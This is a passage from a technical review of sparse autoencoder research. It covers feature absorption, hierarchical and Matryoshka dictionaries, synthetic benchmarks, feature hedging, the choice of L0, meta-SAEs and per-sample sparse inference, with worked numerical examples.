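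The Matryoshka result probably occurs because a parent latent can reduce its prefix's error by including the average of its children's directions. If every dog belongs to one of three equally common breeds with perpendicular directions, the best parent direction contains a third of each breed's direction. Each child latent then has to supply its breed's direction minus that average, and any two of these corrections have a cosine similarity of −0.5. The nested loss can therefore introduce this distortion while removing another.

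Matching pursuit takes more compute at run time because every round compares the residual with the whole dictionary, but users can raise $k$ after training without increasing the error. On four vision models, matching pursuit SAEs also reconstructed activations better than other designs at the same sparsity. Costa and colleagues do not claim the design is a superior SAE, and they warn that it may work poorly for flat or entangled features.

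### Building the tree into the dictionary

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a dictionary that specifies which latents are children of which. It builds on earlier evidence that a language model represents "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and that vectors of the second kind occupy only a few dimensions.

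Their design has a top-level TopK SAE, and each of its latents has a small SAE of its own:

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\!\left(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} a\right) \right)$$

Here $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the strength and direction of top-level latent $j$. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where the small SAE picks a single sublatent, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. A sublatent can contribute only if its parent is active. The loss also includes the reconstruction error of the top level alone, weighted by 0.1, so that the parents help reconstruct the activation as well as gate their sublatents.

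This adds many latents with little extra computation. With 16,384 top-level latents and 16 sublatents each, the dictionary has about 262,000 sublatents. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per activation. With 32 parents active, the small SAEs add less than 2%, according to Muchane and colleagues' formula for computation.

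On Gemma-2-2B, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE with as many top-level latents, although part of this gain may come from having up to 64 active units rather than 32. It also showed less absorption. When the researchers translated 1,000 English passages, its eight strongest latents on the last token changed less between languages. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. The design allows only two levels and one active child per parent, so it suits mutually exclusive categories, such as dog breeds, better than attributes that can occur together.

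*Tree SAE* allows more levels and chooses the parents during training. Researchers often identify parents and children by activation coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires, but the paper points out that high coverage can be accidental. One latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", had near-complete coverage of a latent for political words, such as "Republican", because the time latent fired weakly on all of them. A latent that fires on 20% of all tokens will seem to be the parent of many others.

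The paper therefore adds a reconstruction condition. A linear probe that detects when the child latent fires provides an estimate $d_c^*$ of the child concept's full direction. The score for a pair is

$$S = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent. Both latents must therefore help to build the child concept. If the full spaniel direction is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, the faithful latents $p$ and $c$ both score 0.71, and an unrelated parent scores about zero. An absorbed "spaniel" latent along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ would also pass with 0.71, but it fails on coverage, since "dog" is silent when it fires. The two conditions thus exclude different errors.

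Tree SAE enforces coverage with a gate that sets a child to zero whenever its parent is off. This rules out the absorbed code, because "spaniel" can no longer fire without its parent. For the reconstruction condition, it uses a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE, with the levels of the tree as prefixes. During training, it periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated error. In one test without this step, 8% of the latents on one level were dead.

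In GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. They also had far more parent-child pairs that satisfied both conditions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Tree SAEs are built to satisfy one condition and trained to satisfy the other. The paper describes the number of dead latents, which is still higher than in other SAEs, as the main drawback of such a rigid structure.

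### Artificial data with 16,384 known features

Bussmann and colleagues and Costa and colleagues each reported success on a small toy tree, but with different winners. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to provide a larger, common test. They create each artificial activation in five steps:

1. They draw which features are active, with mild correlations between them. The target frequencies fall from 40% of inputs for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
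2. They switch off every child whose parent is inactive.
3. If several siblings are active, they keep one at random.
4. They give each active feature a strength, usually between 4 and 5, and scale a child's strength with that of its parent.
5. They multiply each strength by the feature's direction in the 768-dimensional space and add up the results, plus a constant offset.

The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. Each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the trees cover 10,880 of the 16,384 features. The other 5,504 have no parent or child. Steps 2 and 3 make children rarer, so step 1 draws them more often to compensate. For example, if a feature should appear on 1% of inputs and its parent appears on 10%, the feature needs a probability of about 10% in step 1, before any correction for competing siblings.

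On average, 34 features are active per input. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is the overlap a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect that SAEs on language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

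### What the SAEs recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds for each setting. They did not include the two tree architectures. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1.

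For comparison, linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The SAE's F1 is an average over latents, so a feature that no latent matches does not lower it, and the real gap between the probes and the SAE could be larger.

The probes' success also shows that the simple SAE encoder is adequate for these data. A JumpReLU latent is itself a linear probe with a threshold, so an encoder with the probes' weights would detect the common features almost perfectly. The problem is that the training objective does not produce the right weights.

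The more powerful encoder in matching pursuit SAEs made feature recovery worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 at an L0 of 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit SAEs, even though their MCC and F1 dropped. They interpret this as matching pursuit fitting superposition noise, the accidental overlap between unrelated features. With more overlap, the residual is more likely to resemble some direction in the dictionary, and choosing that direction lowers the error whether or not the feature is present. Costa and colleagues' tree had only 20 concepts, so it offered few chances for such accidental matches.

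As L0 grew, recall rose and precision fell, the same trade-off that Chanin and colleagues saw with first letters in Gemma Scope. No setting brought both close to the probes' precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968.

Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead in latent quality when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the feature frequencies or the depth of the trees. When the strength of each feature varied more from input to input, the directions improved but F1 fell, because weak activity is hard to tell from noise. Plain L1 SAEs had the best directions under these conditions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why.

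A second group got a different ranking on the same benchmark. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the average best cosine similarity between true and learned directions, without pairing them one-to-one:

| Design | Explained variance, $k$ = 20 | Direction match, $k$ = 20 | Explained variance, $k$ = 100 | Direction match, $k$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
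| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka's last place contradicts the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but TopK's first place does not, because they did not test TopK. The two comparisons used different measures and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss term that revives dead latents separately in each prefix, which helped most at low L0. Their prefixes also had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes match the number of features in the top three levels of their trees. Researchers working on a language model do not know the level sizes. Matryoshka SAEs still led in deeper trees with other level sizes, so this match cannot fully explain their lead, but it is too early to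 treat them as the best choice in general.

### Whether the fault lies in the SAEs or in the linear hypothesis

When SAEs fail on language models, a common explanation is that the models' features may not be linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the bottleneck must be the SAEs and their training, because SAEs still fail on data whose features are linear by construction. Their experiment shows that nonlinear features are not needed to explain poor recovery. But it cannot show that a language model's features are linear, and both problems could be present in a real model.

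Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main result does not separate the effect of hierarchy from that of dictionary width. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, most features cannot have their own latent, and an SAE can lower its error by mixing parts of them into the latents it has. This is called feature hedging, and it must cause some of the shortfall. A perfect score is still possible at this width. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an artificial dictionary, made from the first 4,096 true directions and their true strengths, that scores 1 on both MCC and F1. But training to minimize squared error does not favor this solution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that narrowness causes mixing, and they treat it as part of the problem to solve because they expect the same shortage of latents in language models. That is a reasonable goal for new designs.

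Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which the SAEs had enough latents for every feature. They placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy and 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, with an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

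This result is stronger evidence that the SAEs are at fault than the main SynthSAEBench result, because neither a narrow dictionary nor a hierarchy can explain it. TopK's success also shows that the data contain enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that fixing the number of active latents on every input leaves training less room for alternative codes. It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, so they had to choose these settings without a reference.

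### When flat dictionaries find the right directions

The spaniel example and the proof by Chanin and colleagues both concern which code has the lowest loss, but training may not reach that code. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (September 2026), Plascencia tested this with plain L1 SAEs and 256 features in 64 dimensions. The features came in pairs, and in some pairs one feature could appear only with the other. Plascencia varied the share of such pairs, the sparsity penalty and the width of the dictionary.

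For a pair of nested features, theory predicts that the best dictionary is the absorbed one, in which the child's latent merges the parent and child features. Plascencia counted a merge when a latent was very close to a positive combination of two features but not close to either one alone. Recovery required each of the 256 features to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two.

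None of the 200 training runs produced recovery or a merge. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the latent that best matched a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it. Plascencia calls this state the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time did not change it in the best-aligned setting at a width of 256. Another 3,300 runs used a more common optimizer and covered all 165 combinations of settings. They also produced neither outcome, although a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover every feature.

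Some settings came closer than others:

- **Width** had the clearest effect. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with a latent of their own from 0.1% to 3.6%, and the typical cosine similarity from 0.57 to 0.71.
- **The sparsity penalty** worked best at an intermediate value of 0.003, where about 23 of the 256 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. At 0.01 there were none.
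- **Nesting** made little difference, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. But nesting also made the children 32 times rarer, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

At the best penalty, about 115 of these SAEs' 256 latents were active on a typical input, which contained about six features. With so many active latents in 64 dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct an input well from almost any set of directions. The study therefore mainly shows what can go wrong when an L1 penalty fails to produce a sparse code. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this problem by adjusting the penalty during training until the SAE reached a target L0. Korznikov and colleagues used a TopK SAE and set the number of active latents to the true average number of features per input. It found nearly all the directions, although it had eight times as many features per dimension to recover.

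Absorption can occur only when latents roughly match the features, and few do in the diffuse phase, so dictionaries redesigned for hierarchy would have little absorption to fix there. Plascencia did not test any of these redesigns on these data, but doing so would take little compute, since the 3,300 runs took less than 30 hours of GPU time.

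## Combinations of concepts learned as one unit

Absorption involves a general feature and a specific one, but SAEs can also merge unrelated features. For example, an SAE may learn a single "red square" latent instead of separate latents for "red" and "square", even when knowing that an object is red doesn't help predict whether it is square.

### Eight latents or sixteen

Suppose a model has a direction for each of four colours and four shapes, and every input shows one coloured shape. A dictionary can reconstruct every input exactly with either 4 + 4 = 8 latents for the components, two of them active on each input, or 4 × 4 = 16 latents for the combinations, one of them active on each input. For $n$ attributes with $m$ possible values each, this becomes $nm$ component latents with $n$ active, or $m^n$ combination latents with one active. If the directions are perpendicular and each feature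 has strength 1, the L1 penalty per input is $n$ for components and $\sqrt{n}$ for combinations.

| Attributes | Values of each | Component latents | Combination latents | L1 cost, components | L1 cost, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100,000 | 5 | 2.24 |

The sparsity penalty therefore favors learning combinations, but when the dictionary is limited, there is also pressure to use its latents for individual components. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, adding a "red square" latent to a dictionary that already has "red" and "square" lowers the loss by about 0.056 on each red square. Adding a latent for a feature missing from the dictionary lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time that feature appears. Red squares would therefore have to be about 16 times as common as the missing feature for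 the "red square" latent to be equally useful. Some combinations in real text are that common, so as a dictionary grows, it should gain both latents for new features and latents that combine features it already has.

### A toy model with two colours and two shapes

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the smallest case by training a tiny network to store four features in two dimensions. The features formed two pairs, analogous to red or blue and circle or square, and every input contained one feature from each pair. The network stored red and blue as opposite directions on one axis and circle and square as opposite directions on the other, so each coloured shape lay on a diagonal.

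The researchers then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the two-dimensional activations. When the two features in an input always had equal strength, most latents pointed along the diagonals. In one setting, only one of five SAEs found any true feature. This is not very surprising, since the data then contain only the four combinations. But when the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

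The L1 penalty is still slightly lower with the diagonals in that case. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 0.94 with the diagonals and 1.00 with the true directions. Both codes usually need two active latents, so the diagonals do not lower L0. This advantage would therefore not exist in a TopK SAE with $k$ = 2.

Anders and colleagues also tried inputs that contained only one feature 75% of the time. More SAEs found the true features, but no learning rate or penalty made them do so consistently. By the same arithmetic, the true directions should now incur a smaller penalty than the diagonals (0.63 against 0.77), provided the network still stores the features along two perpendicular axes. The remaining failures may therefore come from training that got stuck rather than from the loss. Penalising similarity between decoder directions did not help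 either. The diagonals are the true directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between directions are the same in both sets.

Taking one feature from each of two sets of two gives four combinations, as many as there are features, whereas two sets of ten would give 100 combinations from only 20 features. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when each combination is rare enough, but they did not test this.

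### Dense variables and sparse tasks

In online discussions, some researchers have raised the broader objection that the variables a network computes with may not be sparse at all. Imagine a network that draws animals using fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. Every number applies to every animal, and the numbers can combine freely, so the network can draw animals it has never seen. An SAE would probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" instead, because one active latent is much sparser than fifty. If the fifty variables are perpendicular and equally strong, using one latent reduces the L1 penalty by a factor of about seven. The latents would be easy to interpret, but the layers that draw the animal would use the fifty numbers, not a variable for "giraffe".

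The usual answer is that tasks are sparse even if the variables within a task are not. A language model can parse Latin, write code and describe animals, but it rarely does all three at once, so the variables for animal size are inactive on most text. The dictionary also has to cover all these tasks, and representing animals with fifty latents that fire together leaves more latents for the other tasks than using a thousand latents for individual animals.

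This is a good reason to expect sparse dictionaries to work at all on language models. It gives less reason to trust individual latents, because the sparsity penalty still favors combinations of concepts within each task. The argument that dictionaries have limited room also weakens as they grow.

### Feature hedging

A dictionary that is too small causes a different kind of mixing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent that feature and ignore the other, but what it learned depended on how the two were related:

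| Relation | Second feature's frequency when the first is present | When the first is absent | Direction of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | First feature only |
| Second requires first | 20% | 0% | First feature plus some of the second |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Same mixture with a weak L1 penalty; first feature only with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | First feature minus some of the second |

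One can calculate the mixture for the hierarchical case. Let the first feature be "dog", with direction $p$, and the second "spaniel", with direction $c$. If the latent's direction is $p\cos\theta + c\sin\theta$, and there is no bias or sparsity penalty, the expected squared error is

$$P(\text{dog alone})\,\sin^2\theta + P(\text{both})\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

"Dog" occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with "spaniel" in 5%. A pure "dog" latent ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.050. The best latent ($\theta \approx 13°$) has an error of 0.038, because it reconstructs spaniels much better and other dogs only slightly worse. Its "spaniel" component is 0.24 times as large as its "dog" component, close to the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues found in training. A stronger L1 penalty does not remove the mixture, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way.

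Hedging thus comes from the reconstruction error, not from the pressure for sparsity that causes absorption. Hedging also changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder intact. A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but makes hedging worse.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, their decoder directions should lose those parts. They measured how far the old directions shifted within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the shift within a space of random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was highest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. Random directions are a lenient baseline because trained latents tend to lie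 where activations vary most, and any change in the dictionary may be concentrated there too, so the trend with width is more convincing than the exact level.

One example does look like hedging. The researchers added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links.

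Hedging also explains why general latents in Matryoshka SAEs take on parts of their children's directions, since the first prefixes are in effect very narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues note that hedging adds a child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two errors can cancel. They gave each prefix a weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix produced an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, making each prefix's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But one weight per prefix cannot balance the errors for every feature. Scores on one benchmark also improved as the weights on the inner prefixes increased, which the researchers could not explain.

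### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* treats too low an L0 as another cause of hedging, because a latent that is not allowed to fire is no more useful than a missing one. In one experiment, five features were each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When the researchers set the L0 to 1.8, the latents for the other four features acquired a component of the first, with the same sign as the correlation, even though training started from the correct dictionary.

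Too low an L0 can produce combination latents as well as blurred ones, as the dog and spaniel formula shows. Suppose 40% of inputs contain a dog that is not a spaniel, 40% contain a spaniel, and the SAE has a latent for each feature but can use only one at a time. With the correct directions, the expected error is 0.4. Tilting the "dog" latent towards "spaniel" can reduce it to 0.15. The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* keeps the "spaniel" latent fixed. If that latent can move too, the error falls to zero when the "dog" latent stays at the dog direction $p$ and the "spaniel" latent moves from the spaniel direction $c$ to $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$.

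A second proof covers any number of features. Whenever some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, a small change to the correct dictionary lowers the error, so training will move away from that dictionary. However, this proof assumes an SAE without biases. It predicts mixing even between independent features, which the experiments did not find, and it cannot explain the negative components. The decoder bias probably accounts for both differences, because it can supply the average contribution of a feature that has no active latent, leaving only the part that depends on which other features are present to be corrected.

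These results undermine the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. On toy data with an average of 11 active features, a trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 when limited to the same L0, so a comparison based on reconstruction error would reject it in favor of the trained SAE.

Too high an L0 also mixes features, but this seems easier to correct. When the researchers started with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The right L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. An SAE with room for only the 25 most common of the 50 features did best at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of those 25 that were active, though some hedging remained.

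*Sparse but Wrong* suggests estimating the right L0 for a language model from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that share unwanted components become more alike. In toy models, this average was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and probes restricted to a few latents also worked best around that value. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, the measure would not detect the merged latents that Anders and colleagues found, because those latents were at the same angles to one another as the true features.

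The estimate of 200 is also higher than the best L0 values for first letters in *A is for Absorption*, which were between about 25 and 100. That study tested how well the latents for a letter detect it. Some of the newer tests use a probe that combines 16 latents, which can compensate for low precision in each of them. The best L0 may therefore depend on how many latents are used together.

### Whether latents are atoms

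Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether an SAE of the right size could find the basic units of a model's computation. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

They tested completeness with a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent adds missing information, the reconstruction should improve. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the sum will include it twice and the reconstruction should get worse. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, had earlier reported results for two SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. They divided the larger SAE's latents by whether their decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any in the smaller one:

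| Latents in the larger SAE | Number | Lower the error when added | Raise the error when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close match (novel) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Close match | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The smaller SAE therefore missed some features entirely. However, about a third of the closely matching latents also lowered the error, so similarity does not cleanly separate the latents that add information from those that don't.

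The larger SAE's other latents mostly represent information the smaller SAE already captures, but more sparsely. Replacing groups of latents in the smaller SAE with their counterparts from the larger one almost always lowered the L0, but generally raised the error. Some of the replacements each closely matched several of the smaller SAE's latents. Leask and colleagues interpret these as combinations, like a "blue square" latent that replaces separate latents for "blue" and "square".

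"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. The original SAE was trained on GPT-2 and had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, and an average of four were active for each decoder direction. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

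GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, matched descriptions of the active meta-latents to the right latent among five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, so this shows that the meta-latents are relevant to the latent, but not that they describe it completely. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so they may be combinations themselves.

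The evidence on uniqueness is more favourable to SAEs. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match in the other SAE. But these SAEs used an L1 penalty, and the research group EleutherAI suggests that how consistently SAEs learn the same latents may depend on their design. If several ways of absorbing features give similar losses, different training runs can produce different latents.

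*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) tries to make latents more atomic during training. It trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalizes the main SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the study's measure of blending by 7.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. The improvement is modest, and the penalty could distort features whose true directions share a component.

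### Choosing a level of decomposition

A direction may split into readable parts that the model does not use separately. To test whether the model uses them separately, one can change one part and see whether later layers respond to that part alone. By this test, the "short" latent in *A is for Absorption* is not atomic for spelling, because its effect on spelling came from its "starts with S" component. "Einstein" might still be atomic when the model recalls who developed relativity, since being German, famous and a scientist is not enough to identify him. The same latent could therefore be atomic for one computation and composite for another.

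The right level also depends on what the user wants to do. A single specific latent works well for detecting mentions of Einstein, but changing the colour of a red square without changing its shape requires separate components. Leask and colleagues tested both detection and editing on GPT-2. For detection, they used one latent at a time to predict labels such as a review's sentiment, and the best dictionary size varied across eight datasets. For editing, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether only that concept became harder to detect. These edits generally became less selective as the dictionary grew. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes for each task, but have no method for predicting which will work best.

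## Recovering familiar concepts in new combinations

An SAE can have separate latents for two concepts and still identify them incorrectly the first time they appear together. One cause is the encoder, which detects each concept with a fixed linear test. Another is the dictionary, whose directions may be wrong. Experiments on synthetic data can separate these causes because researchers know the true dictionary.

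### A perfect probe that fails on French cooking

Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: "French" (1, 0), "law" (−0.5, 0.87) and "cooking" (−0.5, −0.87). At most two concepts are active at once. The training texts cover French law and food law, but not French cooking. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse an example with this structure.

A linear probe for "French" has to give 1 on the "French" direction and 0 on "law". Only the probe (1, 0.58) does both, and it detects "French" perfectly on the training texts. But its inner product with "cooking" is −1, so on a text about French cooking it returns the strength of "French" minus the strength of "cooking". If these are 1 and 0.6, it returns 0.4. This error doesn't appear on the training texts, because "French" is absent whenever "cooking" is present, and a negative reading correctly counts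 as absence. No other linear probe can handle all three pairs, because it would have to be perpendicular to both "law" and "cooking", and no direction in the plane is.

One can still identify the active pair from the activation and then solve for the two strengths, because the activation lies between the "French" and "cooking" directions, in a region that no other pair can reach. This procedure isn't linear, because the equations depend on where the activation lies.

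O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the problem is general by proving that no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can recover every possible code if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. When a feature appears alone, its own latent must output that feature's strength, and every other latent must receive an input of zero or less, which the ReLU turns into zero. When two features appear together, their inputs to each latent add up, so a negative input from one would lower the reading of the other. These inputs must therefore be exactly zero. Each latent then responds only to its own feature, which requires as many dimensions as features.

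The theorem is about recovering every combination exactly. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with older results in which a simple encoder succeeds on most inputs from a particular distribution.

### How interference adds up

Each active feature adds some interference to the readings of the others. Suppose no two directions have a cosine similarity above $\mu$. In the worst case, the interference from $k$ active features all has the same sign and adds up to $k\mu$. To keep this below a fixed error, $\mu$ must shrink like $1/k$. Fitting $m$ directions with so little overlap takes on the order of $\log(m)/\mu^2$ dimensions, or $k^2 \log m$. Garg and colleagues use this argument to show that about $k^2$ dimensions are enough, and a harder argument shows that linear reading needs nearly that many. For nonlinear methods, *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) shows that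 the smaller figure of $k\log(m/k)$ is the best possible, up to a constant, for recovery that tolerates noise.

For a million features with 100 active, these formulas gave the earlier estimates of about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear reading. The second number is a rough guide and not a proven minimum, because it leaves out an unknown constant and applies the theorem outside its valid range. Garg and colleagues' lower bound holds only if the permitted error exceeds $k^{1.5}\sqrt{5/m}$, which is 2.2 here, while the features have strengths of at most 1. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the bound is meant for cases where $k$ is of the order of the logarithm of the number of features (about 14 for a million), and average accuracy can behave differently.

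On a typical input, some interference is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels and the total grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) proves that about $k \log m$ dimensions are then enough for linear reading to succeed with high probability, if the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance.

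For example, suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions has a million features with random directions, and 100 of them are active with strength 1. The interference in each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 would let through about 690 inactive features along with the 100 active ones. A threshold of 0.75 would let through about one inactive feature and miss five or six active ones, which is good enough for many purposes. Weak features are harder to detect. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold that lets through about one inactive feature misses more than 40% of the active ones.

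Real feature directions are not random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so each strengthens the reading of the other. This reinforcement is missing when familiar features appear in a new combination, such as in a text about Christmas in July.

### Solving for each input separately

Per-sample inference replaces the SAE's amortised encoder with a fresh search on each input for the code $h$ that minimises

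$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - Dh \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. The difference in quality between the encoder's code and the best code is the amortisation gap. It is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code every time, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) puts it.

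A standard method for this search is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. When strengths cannot be negative, one step is

$$h \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; h + \eta D^\top (a - Dh) - \eta\lambda\right)$$

The step first rebuilds the activation from the current code and finds the remaining error, $a - Dh$. It then raises the strength of directions that resemble the error and lowers the strength of those that point away from it. The parameter $\eta$ controls the size of the change. Finally, the step subtracts a small constant from every strength and sets negative results to zero.

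Take the French cooking text again, with "French" at 1 and "cooking" at 0.6. The activation is (0.7, −0.52). With $\eta = 2/3$ and $\lambda = 0.03$, ISTA proceeds as follows:

| Step | French | law | cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 0.94 | 0 | 0.54 |

The first step resembles an SAE encoder and nearly misses "cooking", because "French" points partly away from it. By the second step the code already accounts for some of "French", so "cooking" stands out more in the remainder. The final shortfall of 0.06 comes from the L1 penalty. FISTA, a faster variant, carries momentum from one step to the next and typically takes 100–300 steps. Neither algorithm uses information about which pairs appeared in training, so a new pair is no harder to recover than a familiar one, provided the dictionary is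 right.

### Withholding combinations from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, of which 10 were active at a time. With 100 concepts, for example, training inputs that contained the first concept also contained nine others, all from the first half of the list. Inputs without the first concept could contain any of the others. The test inputs paired the first concept with nine from the second half. The SAEs had therefore been trained on every concept, but not on these combinations. The task was to tell whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5.

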